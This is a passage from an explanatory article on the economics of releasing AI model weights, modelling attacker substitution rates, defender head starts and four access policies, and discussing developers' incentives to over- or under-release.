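If θ is 0.6, for example, λ* is 0.525, so release is better if sophisticated attackers would wait less than 1.9 years on average for a substitute. If opportunistic misuse would be so damaging that θ is above 1, withholding is better however quickly sophisticated attackers would find substitutes.

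Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where λ is the attackers' rate. At Commey's illustrative values, with μ at 2.5, a one-year head start works 70 per cent of the time. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay before it published GLM-5.3's weights, would work only 9 per cent of the time, even if Z.ai gave defenders full access throughout.

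Commey compared all four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the inputs. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, open weights with safeguards were best in 33.4 per cent of combinations and controlled access in 32.3 per cent.

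λ depends on when a particular group can use an adequate substitute from any source, so the published lag cannot supply the missing rates. AISI's four to seven months is the time between the releases of two models with similar cyber skills. Suppose an open model matches a closed one five months after the closed one comes out. A state agency that steals equivalent weights after one month is delayed by one month. A hospital that can use only open weights, and needs four months to install any model, is delayed by five months, because it finishes in month nine instead of month four. A software company that buys access to the closed model on the first day is not delayed, unless the provider's safeguards block its work, as they blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

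Even with good measurements, developers would not necessarily choose the policy that is best for society. A closed developer earns subscription income and collects usage data whether or not withholding its weights makes anyone safer, so it may withhold too much. A company that releases weights to sell chips or cloud computing may release too much, since other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.
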